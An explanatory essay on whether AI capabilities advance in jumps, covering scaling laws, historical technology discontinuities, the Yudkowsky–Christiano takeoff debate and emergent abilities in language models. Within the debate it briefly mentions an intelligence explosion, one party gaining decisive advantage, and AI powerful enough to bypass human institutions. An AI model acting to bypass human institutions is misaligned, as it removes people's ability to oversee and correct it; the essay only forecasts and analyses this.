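# Whether AI capabilities grow in jumps, and how general intelligence and economic usefulness scale with compute

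## What is being compared, and what counts as a jump

Large language models, the programs behind most of today's general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI), learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They tend to improve as developers use more computing power, which developers have increased exponentially, by a similar multiple each year. Researchers disagree about whether steady growth in computing power leads to steady growth in a system's test scores, general intelligence and economic usefulness, and whether these three grow together. If they do, people can predict much of the economic future from a chart of computing power, but they can't if capabilities jump suddenly or test scores rise much faster than economic usefulness.

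Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (February 2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the value to society of a steady rise in intelligence is "super-exponential". Under the logarithmic relationship, each tenfold increase in resources would add the same amount of intelligence. If value grew exponentially with intelligence, each of those equal steps would multiply value by the same factor, say three. Super-exponential growth means that the factor itself rises from step to step. Intelligence would then climb slowly and value very fast, and neither would need to jump. Altman's essay contains no measurements of value, and few existed. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which studies professionals who work with AI, calls the link between a model's size and its economic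 usefulness under-explored.

### Test scores, general intelligence and usefulness

Benchmark capability is a system's score on a fixed set of test tasks, such as the percentage of exam questions it answers correctly. Anyone can run the same test on the next model, so these scores are well suited to charting progress.

General intelligence is the ability to do well across many different kinds of tasks. Researchers use different standards for it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition, and proposes measuring where a system falls within the range of human adults on each one. A system could beat 99% of people at one faculty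 and fewer than half at another. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty would be unable to do some ordinary real-world tasks.

Researchers often estimate general intelligence from what many test scores have in common. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and statisticians can extract the single dimension that best accounts for the differences between test-takers. The research group Epoch AI estimates a similar score for AI models, the Epoch Capabilities Index, from many benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied Spearman's idea to 19 language models and five benchmarks. One dimension accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with a typical 40–60% in people. Some of that agreement is unsurprising, because later models beat earlier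 ones at nearly everything and most models learn from overlapping text. The common dimension also seems to account for less of the variation among newer models, although Krakauer had data on only four of them. A more basic objection, which Krakauer takes from the AI researcher François Chollet, is that benchmarks measure skill, which a model can gain from enough training data without gaining any general ability to reason.

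Economic usefulness is the value of the work a system makes possible, minus the costs of running it, checking it and fixing its mistakes. Most estimates leave out some of those costs. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), for instance, values AI output from the time an expert would need for the task and the median wage in the occupation, and leaves expert review, coordination, liability and adoption to later studies.

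A model can have an excellent exam score and middling general intelligence, yet do no work worth paying for. Suppose a company trains a model on decades of old accountancy exams, and it answers 92% of a new paper correctly. On twenty kinds of task unlike anything in its training, it scores near the middle of a sample of adults. A firm then gives it 100 sets of accounts to reconcile, which a bookkeeper normally does for $40 a set. Running the model costs $1 a set, and checking its results costs another $25 a set. Thirty results are wrong and cost $60 each to correct. The firm spends $4,400 on work the bookkeeper would have done for $4,000, so it goes back to the bookkeeper.

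If the next version gets 15 sets wrong instead of 30, the bill falls to $3,500 and the firm has a reason to buy. The model's accuracy need not have jumped, and its exam score might have hardly changed.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined a public leaderboard with twelve benchmarks, four of which stand in for paid professional work or for jobs that take many steps with software tools. Among the 96 model configurations with all twelve scores, one general factor dominated, and the four economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. Several factors together predicted a held-out economic score slightly better than a single general index, at least with the statistical methods that fitted best. Work-like tests therefore rank models much as exams do, with a little extra detail. Zhu places real economic impact outside the study's scope. For example, none of the twelve benchmarks would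 measure the $25 that the invented firm spends on checking each set of accounts.

### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. Inference compute is the number of calculations the trained model uses while it answers or acts. More of either can improve results. A model that works longer on a problem, or makes several attempts at it, often does better, until the returns diminish. A chart that shows only training compute can therefore leave out much of the compute a developer has paid for.

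Loss is a language model's average error in predicting text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and its loss on that piece is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual one. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was one in two, and 2.3 if it was one in ten.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how some measure changes as compute, data or model size grows. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual law for loss as L = A × C^(−α), where L is the part of the loss that more compute can remove, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted to data. With the constants from one well-known set of experiments, halving L takes roughly 90 times the compute, which implies an α of about 0.15. Each tenfold increase in compute then reduces L to about 70% of its previous value, so an L of 100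 falls to 70, then 49, then 34.

This arithmetic is why compute is plotted in factors of ten. On an ordinary axis that runs to 1,000, models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute would all sit in the first tenth of the chart, and progress would seem to fade after them. If both axes are logarithmic, so that each step multiplies the value by a fixed amount, the same points fall on a straight line.

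Benchmark scores behave differently because they have a floor and a ceiling. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, they tend to form an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat top. Fogelson and colleagues argue that these scores reflect a more basic quantity, the number of "nines" of reliability, where 90% correct is one nine and 99% is two. On that scale the line is straight again and has no ceiling, but it is shallow. At an α of 0.15, going from 90% to 99% would take several million times the training compute if nothing else improved. Algorithms and data have also improved, and researchers often include those gains in a figure for "effective compute".

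### Measuring a jump in years

A mathematically smooth curve can still surprise people who extrapolated from its earlier points. For forecasting, the relevant sense of "discontinuity" comes from *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts. A discontinuity in this sense occurs when a particular advance pushes a measure of progress well above what the earlier trend predicted. AI Impacts expresses its size in years of progress at the earlier rate.

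AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a discontinuity in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a long lull followed by a catch-up does not count. The group treats ten years as the threshold for a substantial discontinuity and a hundred for a large one, and it excludes measures that start from zero, where the first step is always infinitely large.

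Computer chess shows how a jump can be measured in years of earlier progress. The Swedish Chess Computer Association played programs against one another and published their Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players corresponds to a chance of winning. The leading program's rating rose from 1,631 at the end of 1984 to 2,935 at the end of 2007, or about 57 points a year. A year later, a new leader, Deep Rybka 3, was rated 3,238. The gain of 303 points equals 5.3 years of earlier progress, consistent with AI Impacts' figure of "a bit over five years" for a jump it dates to 2007. A later AI Impacts study, *Historic trends in chess AI*, dates the jump to 2008 and estimates its size at four years, which is what remains after subtracting the year that passed. Both estimates are below ten years.

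Part of even this modest jump came from hardware, because the association moved to a faster computer at the same time. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) puts the average effect of that change at 120 points. Without those points, the new leader was a little over two years ahead of the trend. Other rating lists that had not changed their machines also recorded a large jump, so some of it came from better software. The ratings then stalled. By the end of 2012 the leader was rated 3,221, almost exactly what extending the 1984 to 2007 trend would have predicted, though the association had used the same computer throughout the stall, which must have held the ratings back.

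The episode shows an ambiguity that matters for AI, because capabilities can jump over time without jumping relative to compute. If a developer trains its next model with a hundred times the compute of the last one, when the field had been increasing compute tenfold at a time, scores may rise sharply in a single month and still match the scaling law exactly.

### How the choice of scale changes the verdict

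Grace points out that progress which slows on one measure always speeds up on some other. As a chess program's speed repeatedly doubles, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially while its Elo rating grows linearly. The 2008 jump also vanishes if we measure expected results against an opponent rated 2,000, where the leading program went from about 99.5% to 99.9%. Both scales are valid, but someone who wants to beat club players and someone who wants the strongest engine in the world will care about different ones. Grace also gives an example from machine translation, where a percentage point of accuracy is arguably worth much more to users at around 90% than at around 30%.

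Whether a change counts as a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) finds eleven jumps of ten years or more in the tonnage of Royal Navy ships if one expects linear or exponential growth, but none if one fits a hyperbola, a curve that steepens faster than an exponential. A verdict is safer if it holds on several scales. For AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped to start the present boom in neural networks, the group checked the error rate, its logarithm and its inverse. It found no jump of more than ten years on any of them, though it had only two years of earlier competition data.

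Technical and economic measures can also show jumps in different places. Boats may improve smoothly until one can reach the next island, and then a new trade opens at once. AI Impacts doubts that such thresholds usually produce leaps in value. If a gun became a hundred times more useful at a bullet speed of 500 metres per second, manufacturers would spend heavily to reach that speed, and the gun that reached it would be far more expensive too. Buyers would see a leap in speed but a much smaller one in value for money. The group presents this as a theoretical argument with little evidence. The argument also depends on manufacturers knowing where the threshold is. The bookkeeping firm's threshold depends on its own costs of checking and repair, which the developer of a general-purpose model may never learn.

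Which models are ahead can depend on the measure. Fogelson and colleagues used one trend in software tasks to compare the leading models with hypothetical cheaper ones that improve more slowly. The cheaper models eventually catch up in their chance of completing a task of fixed length, since no model can exceed 100%. But the leading models' advantage keeps growing when the measure is the length of task a model can complete.

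### Breaks, fast trends and near dates

People who say that AI will "take off" may mean that progress will break from its earlier trend, that it will be very fast without any break, or that some milestone is only a few years off. None of these claims implies the others. A score that doubles every year, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, stays on trend, yet the last year adds more than all the earlier years together. A slow field can break from its trend by making fifty years of progress at once and still improve very little. And a slow trend can reach a milestone next year if it is already close.

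The confusion is common in discussions of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. AI Impacts notes that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, although it could look much like one to onlookers if progress became fast enough. A forecaster can therefore expect upheaval without expecting a discontinuity.

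These differences affect how people can prepare. A true break leaves no slightly weaker predecessor on which to test safeguards, whereas fast but continuous progress does, though the predecessors may be only months apart. AI Impacts links large breaks to two scenarios in particular, one in which a single party gains a decisive advantage over everyone else and one in which a single deployment matters more than all the others. It considers large breaks rare in technology as a whole but leaves open whether AI will have one. Even if progress is smooth, the arrival of advanced AI in the near future would be a problem because legislatures and employers may need years to adapt.

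## What earlier technologies and the human brain suggest

Most earlier technologies improved gradually, which is evidence that AI will too. But the human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and humans have built nuclear power stations and travelled to the Moon, which suggests that a modest change in hardware can have enormous effects. Both precedents come up repeatedly in arguments about whether AI will advance in jumps.

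### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts spent several years looking for jumps in the history of technology. Its researchers gathered about ninety suggestions by asking people online, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt steps. For each suggestion they needed a measure of progress with usable data, and the choice was rarely obvious. Progress in the cotton gin, which removes seeds from raw cotton, could be measured by how much cotton a worker cleans in a day, the cost of cleaned cotton or the number of people injured. When the group described its method, it had not examined, or had only partly examined, about fifty of the suggestions.

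The researchers compared each new record with the earlier trend. After one surprising record they kept the old rate of progress as their forecast, and they adopted a faster rate only after two surprising records in a row. They call a jump "robust" if a researcher then judged that the earlier trend had been clear enough for the departure to mean much.

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports on 38 trends. Ten events produced a robust jump of more than a hundred years' progress in at least one trend, and five more produced robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 events beat the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too noisy or sparse for the gap to be remarkable. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one large robust jump.

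The researchers went looking for jumps, so that 32% is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for technology in general. In the average trend, large robust jumps occurred about once per thousand years, but they supplied 14% of all the progress because a single jump can equal centuries of ordinary progress. At that rate, someone who followed thirty unrelated measures of AI for ten years would have roughly a one-in-four chance of seeing at least one. The rate for a modern technology could be higher, because most of the jumps came after 1800 and the average includes long periods in which little happened. Grace concluded that large jumps are more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

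Trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, jumped far more often than others. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, including less certain jumps, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Only three trends came close to measuring value net of costs. None of them jumped, but they were also the hardest to measure, so the evidence is weakest for the trends most relevant to economic usefulness.

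The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, shows that a technology can make a large jump in size without a matching jump in economic value. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was around 400 years ahead of the trend in size. It remained unsurpassed on many measures for about forty years. But its owners never filled its cargo holds, and after years of losses they sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cable.

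Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the speed of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. One example is superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. The highest temperature at which one worked had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year until 1987, when a new ceramic put the record 140 years ahead of the trend. According to AI Impacts, the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace describes the link between jumps and changes in speed as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, rather than a pause while the old trend catches up.

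### Nuclear weapons and the first flight across the Atlantic

Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per kilogram rose only from half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful per kilogram as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 years under other assumptions about the trend. The main cause seems to be that nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones.

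The cost of that energy did not fall in the same way. In 2014 dollars, producing one more Nagasaki-type bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. A ton of TNT cost about $10,500, and the same energy from ammonium nitrate cost about $5,600. Dividing the cost of the whole wartime project among the nine bombs built by then raises the nuclear figure to $111,000. The comparison is rough because the conventional prices cover only the explosive, not the rest of the bomb. Nuclear weapons later became much cheaper for the energy they release, at around $400 a ton under a 2013 American plan for 3,000 weapons.

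Energy per dollar isn't the same as military usefulness, though. One aircraft could deliver a nuclear bomb, while the same energy in TNT would have taken thousands of bomber flights. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, notes that planes and crews seem to have cost far more than the bombs they carried, so the full cost of an attack may have fallen more abruptly than the cost of the explosive. There is therefore some doubt about whether usefulness jumped too, even in the best-known case of a jump in technology.

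The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, produced a jump without any new physics. Ocean liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a substantial jump. But early aircraft could fly only a few hundred feet. By the time a modified bomber flew the roughly 1,600 miles across, aircraft were about four times as fast as the best liner, and the record for carrying a military payload across the Atlantic advanced by the equivalent of 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

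Aircraft had gradually gained speed and range. The crossing record jumped because their speed didn't count until they could reach the other side. AI could progress the same way if models improved for years at most parts of a job but could not finish it, and then learned the last part.

People who know where such a threshold lies can sometimes predict the jump. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it needs a speed of roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, which is many times faster than the aircraft of the 1950s. Grace argues that anyone who had tracked the speed of rockets could have forecast that delivery times would fall sharply once rockets could fly that far.

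### Why spending can smooth out a leap in value

The Atlantic flight is an instance of what AI Impacts calls a payoff threshold, like the bullet speed in its gun example. AI Impacts replied that heavy spending to reach such a threshold early smooths out the jump in value, and prices make the effect easier to see.

Suppose that today's gun fires at 100 metres per second, is worth $100 to its buyer and costs $80 to make, so each dollar of cost yields $1.25 of value. A gun that passes the threshold of 500 metres per second is worth $10,000, and manufacturers will build one as soon as they can do it for a little less than that, say $9,500. Bullet speed then rises fivefold and the value of a gun a hundredfold, but each dollar of cost yields only $1.05. As manufacturing improves, the cost falls to $5,000 and then to $2,500, so the value per dollar rises gradually to $2 and then to $4 instead of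 jumping when the threshold is passed.

Now suppose that no buyer will spend more than $80 on a gun. Manufacturers have to wait until the fast gun also costs $80, and when it does, the value per dollar jumps from $1.25 to $125. Value per dollar grows smoothly only if someone is willing and able to pay for an expensive early version.

The reply also fails if nobody knows that the threshold exists. A few years before 1945, even physicists did not generally think nuclear weapons were possible, and the United States began a huge programme almost as soon as it took the idea seriously. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* infers that people discovered these weapons after they had already become worth building. Their high early cost resembles the gun example but had a different cause. Extra money also doesn't help if it can't produce the missing idea, or if a cheap discovery suddenly removes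 most of the cost.

Investors may also fail to look ahead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe, raised this point in a 2021 written discussion with Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, who both expected more gradual change. He noted that shares connected to the Chinese property developer Evergrande were swinging sharply weeks after he had first read about the firm's troubles. If busy financial markets could react so late, he saw little reason to expect companies to pay for weak early versions of AI at just the right time. Christiano answered that the wider market had moved only 1.5% since the previous Friday.

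### Whether matching humans is a threshold

Of the payoff thresholds AI Impacts lists, only competition with people is specific to AI. In an economy where humans do nearly all the thinking, a system might become far more valuable when it goes from slightly worse than a human to slightly better, even if nothing special happens inside it.

AI Impacts replies that there is no single human level to cross. People differ widely in skill, and a system may beat them at one task years before it matches them at another. Its value then grows task by task. The group concedes that this gradual growth doesn't occur if an employer has to choose between a person and a machine for the whole job. It also accepts that some strengths don't transfer, since a computer that reacts quickly but can't drive safely can't give its quick reactions to a human driver.

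Yudkowsky gave the example of a self-driving car that can handle 99% of road situations. He called it nearly worthless economically because it still needs a driver, although it could work in a new city that kept other cars out. Christiano thought that the AI systems of the time, such as OpenAI's language model GPT-3, earned little mainly because they were "dumb", and much less because they couldn't cover every case. This matters for forecasting because each improvement should add some value if low intelligence is the main obstacle, whereas most of the value arrives with the last few percent of cases if the obstacle is incomplete coverage. The exact coverage needed would then depend on the cost of checking the system's work and fixing its failures.

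### A brain three times as large

An adult human brain weighs about 1,350 grams, and a chimpanzee's weighs a little under 400. In 2009 Azevedo and colleagues counted cell nuclei in samples of liquefied human brains and estimated that the brain has about 86 billion neurons. About 16 billion of these are in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that supports language and planning. A chimpanzee's brain is estimated to have around 28 billion neurons. In 2016 Collins and colleagues found 3.7 billion in one half of a chimpanzee's cortex, which implies about 7.4 billion in both halves. Humans therefore have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees overall and a little over twice as many in the cortex.

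Some researchers infer that a modest increase in computing hardware can bring a huge increase in general intelligence. AI developers have often more than tripled training compute from one model to the next. Under the scaling law from the previous section, tripling compute would reduce the removable part of a model's loss by only about 15%. If AI resembled the step from chimpanzee to human, an improvement that small could separate a system that never does science from one that does.

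The comparison has weaknesses. The number of neurons measures the brain's size, so it corresponds more closely to model size than to training compute. Humans also learn through a much longer childhood. And size alone isn't enough for human-level intelligence, since elephants have brains about two and a half times as heavy as ours.

*Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, a follow-up to the discussion with Christiano and Cotra, considers why elephants are less intelligent than humans despite having larger brains. Carl Shulman, who had looked into the evolutionary evidence, pointed out that about 98% of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, where they probably help control the trunk. The human cortex has three times as many neurons as the elephant's, although the elephant's is twice as heavy. Shulman also suggested that many large animals gain less from being clever. An animal that grazes,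 or has no hands, can do less with a good idea, so natural selection is less likely to favour a brain that uses a lot of energy.

Primates also pack their neurons unusually densely. In rodents, brain mass grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power 1.6, and in primates to the power 1.1. Tripling the neurons would make a rodent's brain almost six times as heavy, but a primate's only a little over three times. Signals have less distance to cover in a compact brain. Shulman took this as evidence of better hardware, and saw no strong sign that a new kind of mental "software" separated humans from other apes.

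Even among humans, brain size accounts for only part of the difference in ability. Shulman put the correlation between brain volume and cognitive test results at 0.3 to 0.4 after correcting for errors in the tests, which corresponds to 9–16% of the variation. He leaned towards the view that brain size, experience and motivation matter in much the way that model size, data and training goals matter in AI, but said nobody had shown this conclusively.

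Cotra raised a problem for Yudkowsky's view. If the decisive innovation came long before humans appeared and let primate brains grow efficiently, its counterpart in AI may already exist. It could be the neural network itself or the standard method of training one. The remaining progress would then come from making networks larger, which developers can plan and outsiders can chart.

### What natural selection favoured

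Christiano's main reply is that natural selection rewarded chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing in forests, not for engineering, so their uselessness as engineers is weak evidence about how hard it would be to make a moderately useful animal. In his essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) quote at length, he writes that chimps "are nearly useless because they aren't optimized to be useful". Progress tends to be steady in whatever a process selects for and can be erratic in everything else. AI developers do select for usefulness, and they will give up speed or low cost to get general abilities early, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more steadily this time.

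AI Impacts takes a similar argument further. It isn't clear that humans improved on earlier hominids by an unusual amount at surviving and getting on with their group. If they didn't, someone who had bred for human-like achievements from the start could have produced an animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was recognisably like us but somewhat worse at everything. The lack of animals with abilities between those of chimpanzees and humans would then be an accident of what evolution selected for.

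The group also doubts that individual intelligence explains most of the gap. Humans can talk, so one person's discovery can spread and outlive its discoverer. A modern engineer draws on thousands of years of other people's discoveries, while a chimpanzee has very little to draw on, so the gap between them reflects more than a difference in brains. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* therefore restates Christiano's claim to say that human progress would have been less abrupt if evolution had favoured the ability to accumulate culture all along.

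Language models learn from humanity's written record from the start, so tripling a model's size doesn't give it access to accumulated knowledge for the first time, as a slightly better brain may have done for our ancestors. Pope also rejects the analogy with human evolution in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, particularly the idea that training will create fast learners inside AI systems that make gains faster than the training process does, as human culture outpaced evolution.

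But culture can also be a reason to expect a threshold. A group that forgets skills as quickly as it invents them makes no progress, while one that forgets slightly fewer can build on what it knows for thousands of years. A small difference between individuals could therefore eventually have a vast effect. Whether AI has a similar threshold ahead depends on whether systems can build on their own discoveries, which we can't infer from the size of the human brain.

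### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky accepts that evolution wasn't selecting for engineers, but he thinks this strengthens his case. Natural selection favoured brains that were good at chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals, and those brains could also design nuclear plants. He infers that, since evolution adds a fairly small number of genes at a time, some small change to a chimpanzee-like mind must open up many new fields at once. He considers this a fact about which minds are possible, so it holds whatever AI developers select for. He calls Christiano's position an argument from ignorance, because it explains why AI might be different without showing that any intermediate kind of mind exists.

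Yudkowsky also rejects the inference that similar technology has similar impact. Christiano expects a slightly worse AI to appear before an extremely powerful one and to have nearly as large an effect. Yudkowsky replies that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology of humans but far less than 10% of the impact. He also knows of no cryptocurrency that, a year before Bitcoin, had nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

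Feedback can turn a tiny technical difference into a huge practical one. Yudkowsky's example is a nuclear pile in which each neutron leads, on average, to either 0.999 or 1.001 new ones. A million neutrons would become about 45 after ten thousand rounds in the first case, and about 22 billion in the second. He expects something similar when AI becomes able to improve AI. Christiano answers that we can measure how well AI systems do AI research, and that any such measure should rise gradually. Both could be right, since the average number of new neutrons per neutron in the pile also rises gradually.

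Yudkowsky conceded that modern training methods, which absorb shallow patterns from enormous amounts of data, had already produced systems that were broader than an animal at a comparable stage, though less intelligent. He granted that such systems might have large effects before anything with human-like generality appeared, but denied that we should assume they would.

Both men also used the game of Go as a test case within AI itself. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, and Yudkowsky regarded this as a clear break in the trend. Christiano tried to measure the break. By DeepMind's figures, the strongest later version of AlphaGo was about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012, and he put the earlier rate of progress at about 200 points a year. At that rate the gain would have taken sixteen years, but it took about five, which put AlphaGo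 about eleven years ahead of the trend. After allowing for faster hardware and flaws in the ratings, he lowered his estimate to about ten years.

The ten-year estimate comes from the side that expects smooth progress, yet it exactly meets AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial jump. Christiano explains the jump by saying that very few people had been working on Go, and that DeepMind then spent far more than anyone before it. If so, the jump fits the rule that progress in neglected fields is erratic. Shulman had bet on AlphaGo to beat Lee, partly because of the earlier trend and the increase in spending. Yudkowsky suspected that people who like smooth graphs can usually find one after the fact, but Christiano pointed out that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

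### What the two sides predict

None of them drew curves of general intelligence and economic usefulness against compute, but their positions imply different shapes. Christiano expects general intelligence to rise fairly steadily as compute and research grow, and usefulness to rise with it, because developers will sell each improvement. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

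Yudkowsky expects a sharp bend in how general intelligence scales with compute. He thinks extra compute will add broad but shallow abilities until someone finds a design that generalises as humans do, after which the same compute will produce far more capable AI. AI may have little measurable economic effect before the bend. He argued that regulation and slow adoption hold back most of the economy, so world output could stay close to its trend until AI is powerful enough to bypass human institutions.

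Shulman disagreed with him about the economy. He expected AI to create a great deal of value while its general intelligence was still below ours, with vast experience making up for part of the gap. He listed sectors where regulation leaves plenty of room for automation, such as manufacturing, warehouses, finance and software. He also thought usefulness would rise faster than the underlying technology improved, because later systems could help install themselves and would depend less on human colleagues. He therefore expected usefulness to accelerate without a jump, much as Altman proposed four years later. Once AI broadly matched humans, however, he expected an intelligence explosion in less than a year.

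These forecasts are hard to test because they agree on much of what happens along the way. For example, Shulman predicted rapid growth in the use of AI chips, but Yudkowsky also found that plausible. Shulman said that large kinks in the error curves for automated programming or for problems from the Putnam mathematics competition would show that Yudkowsky was right. The kinks would have to come from a single discovery much bigger than the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, and not simply from more compute. Yudkowsky agreed that such kinks were much more likely on his view, but did not predict that they would appear within the following three years.

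AI Impacts said more explicitly what would change its mind. It wanted to know whether individual humans far exceed apes on particular mental abilities that evolution could plausibly have been favouring, how much of human success comes from individual ability and how much from sharing discoveries, and how closely brain size tracks important skills. Shulman's correlations help with the last question, but only within humans. The group would reconsider its view of AI's competition with people if there were evidence that humans vary very little in some widely important ability. It would also expect more jumps in AI if recent progress already included a substantial one on a measure that people had been trying to improve. Progress in Go may be an example, depending on how much effort one thinks people had put into it before DeepMind began.

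In 2018, the group found none of the arguments for a large jump convincing. But Grace (2018) wrote in *Will AI see sudden progress?* that she was probably missing something, because many people who had thought about the subject gave a sudden, local takeoff a substantial probability.

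## Abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models grow

Language models allow a more direct test than ships or brains, because developers train similar models at many sizes and can ask them all the same questions. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and large ones did much better. It calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

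### The jumps that started the debate

One example is an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many contributors. The questions involve adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero as training compute rose through several factors of ten, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 calculations, in a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns). Google's LaMDA models showed a similar jump, but only at 10^23 calculations and 68 billion parameters.

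A model's failure at a task can be a poor guide to whether a larger model will fail. Given only one worked example, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training method caused the failure. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute, later did better than chance without the changes they had suggested.

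The model size at which an ability appears can also change. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models had scored near chance. Wei and colleagues thought that better training data or differences in design might be responsible. An ability that first appears in a very large model may therefore appear later in a much smaller one, for reasons that a chart of compute alone wouldn't show.

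Wei later added in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the abilities were notable because nobody had specified them and the models were trained only to predict the next word. This fits Christiano's argument about chimpanzees, because training selects for low loss, which falls smoothly, and the ability to do arithmetic is only a by-product.

### How scoring can create a jump

Wei and colleagues warned that strict scoring could make steady progress look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed this idea into a general explanation and tested it in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023).

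A language model writes in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or digits. If an answer has n tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then the whole answer is right with probability p^n. The same calculation applies to a job with n steps.

| Chance that each step is right | All 20 steps right | All 100 steps right | Average errors in 20 steps |
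|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% | 2 |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 1 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.2 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 0.02 |

A small gain in accuracy on each step, from 95% to 99%, more than doubles the chance of finishing a 20-step job without a mistake and makes a flawless 100-step job about sixty times as likely.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent. Mistakes often cluster, for instance when a model misreads a question and gets much of the answer wrong. Suppose a model gets 95% of the steps right across many 20-step jobs, but makes all its mistakes in one job out of ten, where it gets half the steps wrong. It completes 90% of the jobs perfectly, whereas the formula, which assumes independent errors, predicts 36%. The formula helps explain why long tasks are hard, but its prediction for a particular system can be far off.

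Exact scoring doesn't guarantee a sudden rise, either. If L is the model's loss on each token of the answer, its chance of getting each token right is e^(−L), and its chance of getting all n tokens right is e^(−nL). Raising the score from 1% to 50% means cutting nL from 4.6 to 0.69, so the loss has to fall by a factor of 6.6. Under the scaling law from the first section, where tenfold compute removes about 30% of the loss, that would take roughly 300,000 times the compute. This figure is the same for answers of any length. A longer answer delays the rise but doesn't make it steeper on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis. A sharp jump requires the loss on the task to fall much faster than a model's overall loss usually does. If the task loss halved with each doubling of compute, the score would rise from 1% to 50% with less than seven times the compute.

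Multiple-choice questions can create a jump even when answering them doesn't require a chain of steps. The model usually gets a mark only if it assigns its highest probability to the correct option. A model that gave the correct option 30% and a wrong one 31% on every question would score zero. If the 30% rose to 32% at the wrong option's expense, it would get full marks. Real questions vary in difficulty, so real scores don't jump this far. But the example shows how scoring could produce jumps on tasks where the model only has to choose an answer. Wei and colleagues had cited jumps on such tasks as a point against the scoring explanation.

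### What happened when researchers changed the scoring

Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they counted only perfect answers, accuracy on longer answers jumped suddenly as the models grew. They then scored the same outputs by how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct them. On that measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

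A small test can also hide a weak ability. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right will probably score zero on a test of a hundred sums. With a larger test, every GPT-3 model did better than chance, even when only perfect answers counted. The four models that OpenAI offered at the time were also far apart in size. The largest had 175 billion parameters and the next largest had 6.7 billion, a 26-fold gap, so a steady improvement between them would look the same as a sudden one.

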